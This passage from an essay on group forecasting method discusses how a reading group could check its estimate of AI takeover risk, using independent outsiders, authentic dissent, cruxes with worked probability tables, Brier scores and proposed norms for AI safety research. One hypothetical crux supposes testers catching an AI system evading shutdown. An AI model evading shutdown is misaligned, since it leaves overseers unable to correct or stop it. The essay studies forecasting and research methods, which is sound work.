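Each member then lists their main reasons and where they got them. Suppose the twelve list 36 reasons from nine sources, and ten members rely on "AI 2027", directly or through a friend. No one seems to have run a trial of this step. The case for it comes from the models, in which the average of twelve estimates that share half their error is less accurate than the average of two independent estimates.

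Asking people where they first heard an argument can fail because they forget, or name a respectable paper when a podcast convinced them. A group can also overreact when it learns that ten of its members rely on one source. The group has one piece of evidence instead of ten, but that evidence may still be good.

Next, the group writes two pages on a takeover and two on a future in which companies keep control of their systems. Better evidence supports this step. Explaining how a second team could win made baseball fans less overconfident, provided that the win was plausible.

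Equal space can also create false balance. Two pages on each future might make each seem 50% likely, just as a debate between one climate scientist and one denier can make the science look evenly split. The stories should help members notice possibilities, and their length shouldn't affect anyone's estimate.

### Choosing people who can object

An outsider is most useful for finding mistakes that the members share, so someone who reads the same forums and has the same funder won't help much. Suppose the group recruits an economist who studies how firms adopt technology, an aviation safety engineer, a virologist and a programmer who trains language models. None is a friend of a member or takes money from a member's funder. Their private estimates average 1.5%.

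Four people may be enough to check a group's estimates. In the reef trial, the average of all 58 people who finished was no more accurate than that of a typical group of five to nine. Hemming and colleagues found that reputation was a poor guide to whom to ask. The most accurate people weren't among those their peers had recommended, and neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. Participants recommended 85 men and 37 women as experts. Yet when people gave ranges meant to contain the answer 80% of the time, the typical woman's did so 81% of the time and the typical man's 61%, partly because the women's ranges were wider.

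Asking each recruit to suggest others is convenient, but in a small field the recommendations can lead back to the same group of friends. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* describes an IDEA exercise on AI and the military whose organisers found some of their 33 participants this way. They also aimed for a balance of professions, which lowers that risk without removing it.

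Outsiders also need relevant knowledge. Rowe and Wright describe a 1971 experiment with panels of computing staff and naval personnel. Over successive rounds, the panels became more accurate on questions in their own field and less accurate on questions outside it. The virologist can say how hard it would be to kill everyone with a pathogen, but if she has never studied how language models learn, her view on whether a model would deceive its testers may be no better than a stranger's. The group should ask her mostly about pathogens and not defer to her overall estimate just because she is independent, since that estimate would also be unreliable.

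The group should keep its own average separate from the outsiders' average and see which reasons change people's minds. If it combined them, it could get almost any answer between 1.5% and 18% by choosing how many outsiders to invite. Even before any discussion, adding four outsiders at 1.5% would lower the group's average from 18% to about 14%, and adding twelve would lower it to about 10%.

Groups can also choose outsiders for show. A weak critic lets members feel that they have faced the opposition, and perhaps leaves them more confident than before. Asking sceptics to pick their own representative would help, as would publishing the objections that nobody could answer.

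### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

A group could much more easily have one of its members argue against takeover for an evening. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has spent years testing whether such role-playing works. In an experiment she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and learned that two other people also favoured a low award. Sometimes another person argued for a high one. Participants were told either that this was the person's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, so any difference in the results had to come from whether participants thought the dissenter was sincere.

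According to *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), an earlier comparison found that a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. The 2001 experiment measured the number and quality of solutions that groups produced. Real dissent worked better than three versions of devil's advocacy, including one in which people knew that the advocate actually held the view she was defending, so calling the objection a role seems to have been enough to weaken it.

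Nemeth's explanation is that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending (interview in Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*). She also says that a lone dissenter, even when wrong, frees others to think for themselves.

An appointed critic may well be good at finding weak assumptions, even if she rarely changes how the others think. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups that used dialectic inquiry, a structured debate between opposing positions, but they took longer to make a plan. The comparison didn't include real dissenters.

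The reading group doesn't need to appoint a devil's advocate, because one of its members already thinks the chance of takeover is 2%. If she is willing to explain why, the others should treat what she says as her real view, because they would learn less from it if they assumed she was playing a role.

### Restating the case and finding cruxes

Before they argue, members and outsiders write summaries of each other's case and revise them until the other side accepts them. There is little evidence that this step helps. Participants in the institute's collaboration could summarise their opponents' arguments well, but their estimates still hardly changed. Writing the summaries probably keeps people from arguing against claims nobody made, though a polite outsider may approve a poor summary just to move on.

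AI systems could help with the drafting. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) describes two camps of psychologists who disagreed about how people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. Language models extracted and organised the competing claims and proposed experiments. The researchers refined the designs and ran two experiments, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged when they saw the results.

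Mellers and colleagues didn't compare the AI-assisted collaboration with one that had no AI help, so the models may have contributed little to the agreement. The psychologists could also run an experiment that directly addressed their dispute, which the reading group can't do. A language model may have seemed impartial to people arguing about faces, but a sceptic of AI companies has less reason to trust one of those companies' models to summarise a debate about AI risk.

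Once the sides understand each other, they can look for questions whose answers would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute gives separate examples of a good crux for a concerned person at 25% and for a sceptic at 1%. In each example, the person thinks the event in question has a 20% chance of happening. Suppose the same event was a good crux for both a member of the reading group and the economist.

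| | Member's estimate | Economist's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| The event happens (20% chance) | 6.2% | 3.37% | 2.83 points |
| It doesn't happen (80% chance) | 29.7% | 0.41% | 29.29 points |

If the event happens, they will nearly agree. But both think it probably won't, and in that case they will be further apart than they are now. The expected gap is 0.2 × 2.83 + 0.8 × 29.29, or 24 points, the same as it is now.

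Each person's two possible estimates must average to their present one. So if both people agree on how likely the event is, and her estimate stays above his whether or not it happens, the expected gap must equal the present gap.

The question is still worth asking, even though the answer is unlikely to bring the two people's estimates closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that a question like this would be 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI causes a catastrophe.

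For that, they need a question whose answer they predict differently. Suppose the member gives a 50% chance, and the economist a 5% chance, that testers will catch an AI system evading shutdown within three years. If it happens, she will go to 34% and he to 10.5%. If it doesn't, she will drop to 16% and he to 0.5%. On average, she expects the gap to shrink to 19.5 points and he expects it to shrink to about 16, with each expecting the change to come from the other's estimate.

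Such questions are hard to find. In the institute's project, the concerned group's best cruxes tended to be about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. The reading group may need a separate list for each side.

### Scores and reasons for moving

All sixteen people then forecast whether each of ten events will happen within a year. The Brier score, which the intelligence tournament used, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event happens, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49, so lower is better.

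Hemming and colleagues write that a person's record on closely related questions is the best guide to how well they will do. The members could therefore use the scores to decide whom to trust on next year's AI models, but they shouldn't use them to weight everyone's takeover estimates. The list should include some questions on company behaviour and regulation, so that the results don't all depend on how fast AI improves.

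Finally, everyone gives a second private estimate with a reason for any change. Suppose seven members don't move, and the others answer as follows:

| First estimate | Second estimate | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | Three of her arguments came from "AI 2027" |
| 30% | 20% | He had counted a friend's opinion and the friend's source separately |
| 34% | 26% | The aviation engineer explained how companies catch faults before release |
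| 20% | 13% | Everyone else seemed to be going down |
| 5% | 9% | The programmer described how little testers can see inside a model |

The average falls from 18% to 15%. About two of those three points come from members who found that they had been double counting, and about a third of a point comes from new information, which lowered one member's estimate and raised another's. The remaining 0.6 comes from a member who moved his estimate toward everyone else's. The group should ask him to answer again without seeing the other estimates, since otherwise it would be correcting one social influence with another.

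People can misreport their reasons, and someone who only wanted to please the guests may say the engineer persuaded her. Writing the reason down at the time at least prevents her from inventing a better one a year later.

### What a check costs

An IDEA exercise takes two weeks to four months to prepare and then two to six weeks to run, according to Hemming and colleagues. If each of the sixteen people in the example spends 15 hours on it, the total is 240 hours, a fifth of the time the twelve members would spend in 50 two-hour meetings. This could be worthwhile once a year, or before several members change careers because of the estimate, but not for every number the group discusses.

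Outsiders have less reason to stay than members do. In the reef trial, 18 of the 76 participants withdrew after the first round, mostly because they were too busy. If each of four outsiders were as likely to leave as those participants were, the group would have about a two-in-three chance of losing at least one, so it would do better to invite six.

Some evidence is too sensitive to show to every outsider. A member may know about an unreleased model, or the case for expecting a takeover may depend on details that would help someone make a weapon. The group could show the evidence to one trusted outsider, who tells the other outsiders whether the argument depends on it. Trusting her report is worse than seeing the evidence themselves, but better than relying only on members.

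### Proposed rules for AI safety research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes making outside checks routine in the field. Its eight principles would, among other things, require researchers to report failures as well as successes, keep a list of what they don't know, and have an independent team try to break any major safety claim. Early conceptual work would need only light checks, while claims that a company uses to justify releasing a system would need all of them. The first list of principles also recommends devil's advocates, though the summary scoring rules don't mention them.

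The code has four levels of disclosure for sensitive material, from full publication to delayed release. A committee that includes an independent safety reviewer and normally an outside expert would decide what to withhold. It would publish a log of the decision and say when it will reconsider it, so that researchers couldn't hide an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous.

The evidence that the field needs such rules is suggestive but thin. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations in some depth, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. One person coded all ten papers, and the confidence interval for the share citing an independent check runs up to 28%. A separate audit scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. According to the audit's text, independent verification scored near zero in every area of research, but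 its table gives averages of 0.75 to 1 in three of the four areas.

Nobody has shown that papers that follow the code are more reliable, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* acknowledges that the code is a proposal that still needs validation. Researchers might also learn to meet its formal requirements without inviting serious criticism. To counter this, the code would require random audits, and an outside team would have to test important claims chosen by lottery.

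Another obstacle is that a lab that pays for hostile tests of its own work may fall behind one that doesn't. The paper suggests that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety research budgets for teams with a credible plan to refute prominent claims, so that no lab has to pay for these tests alone.
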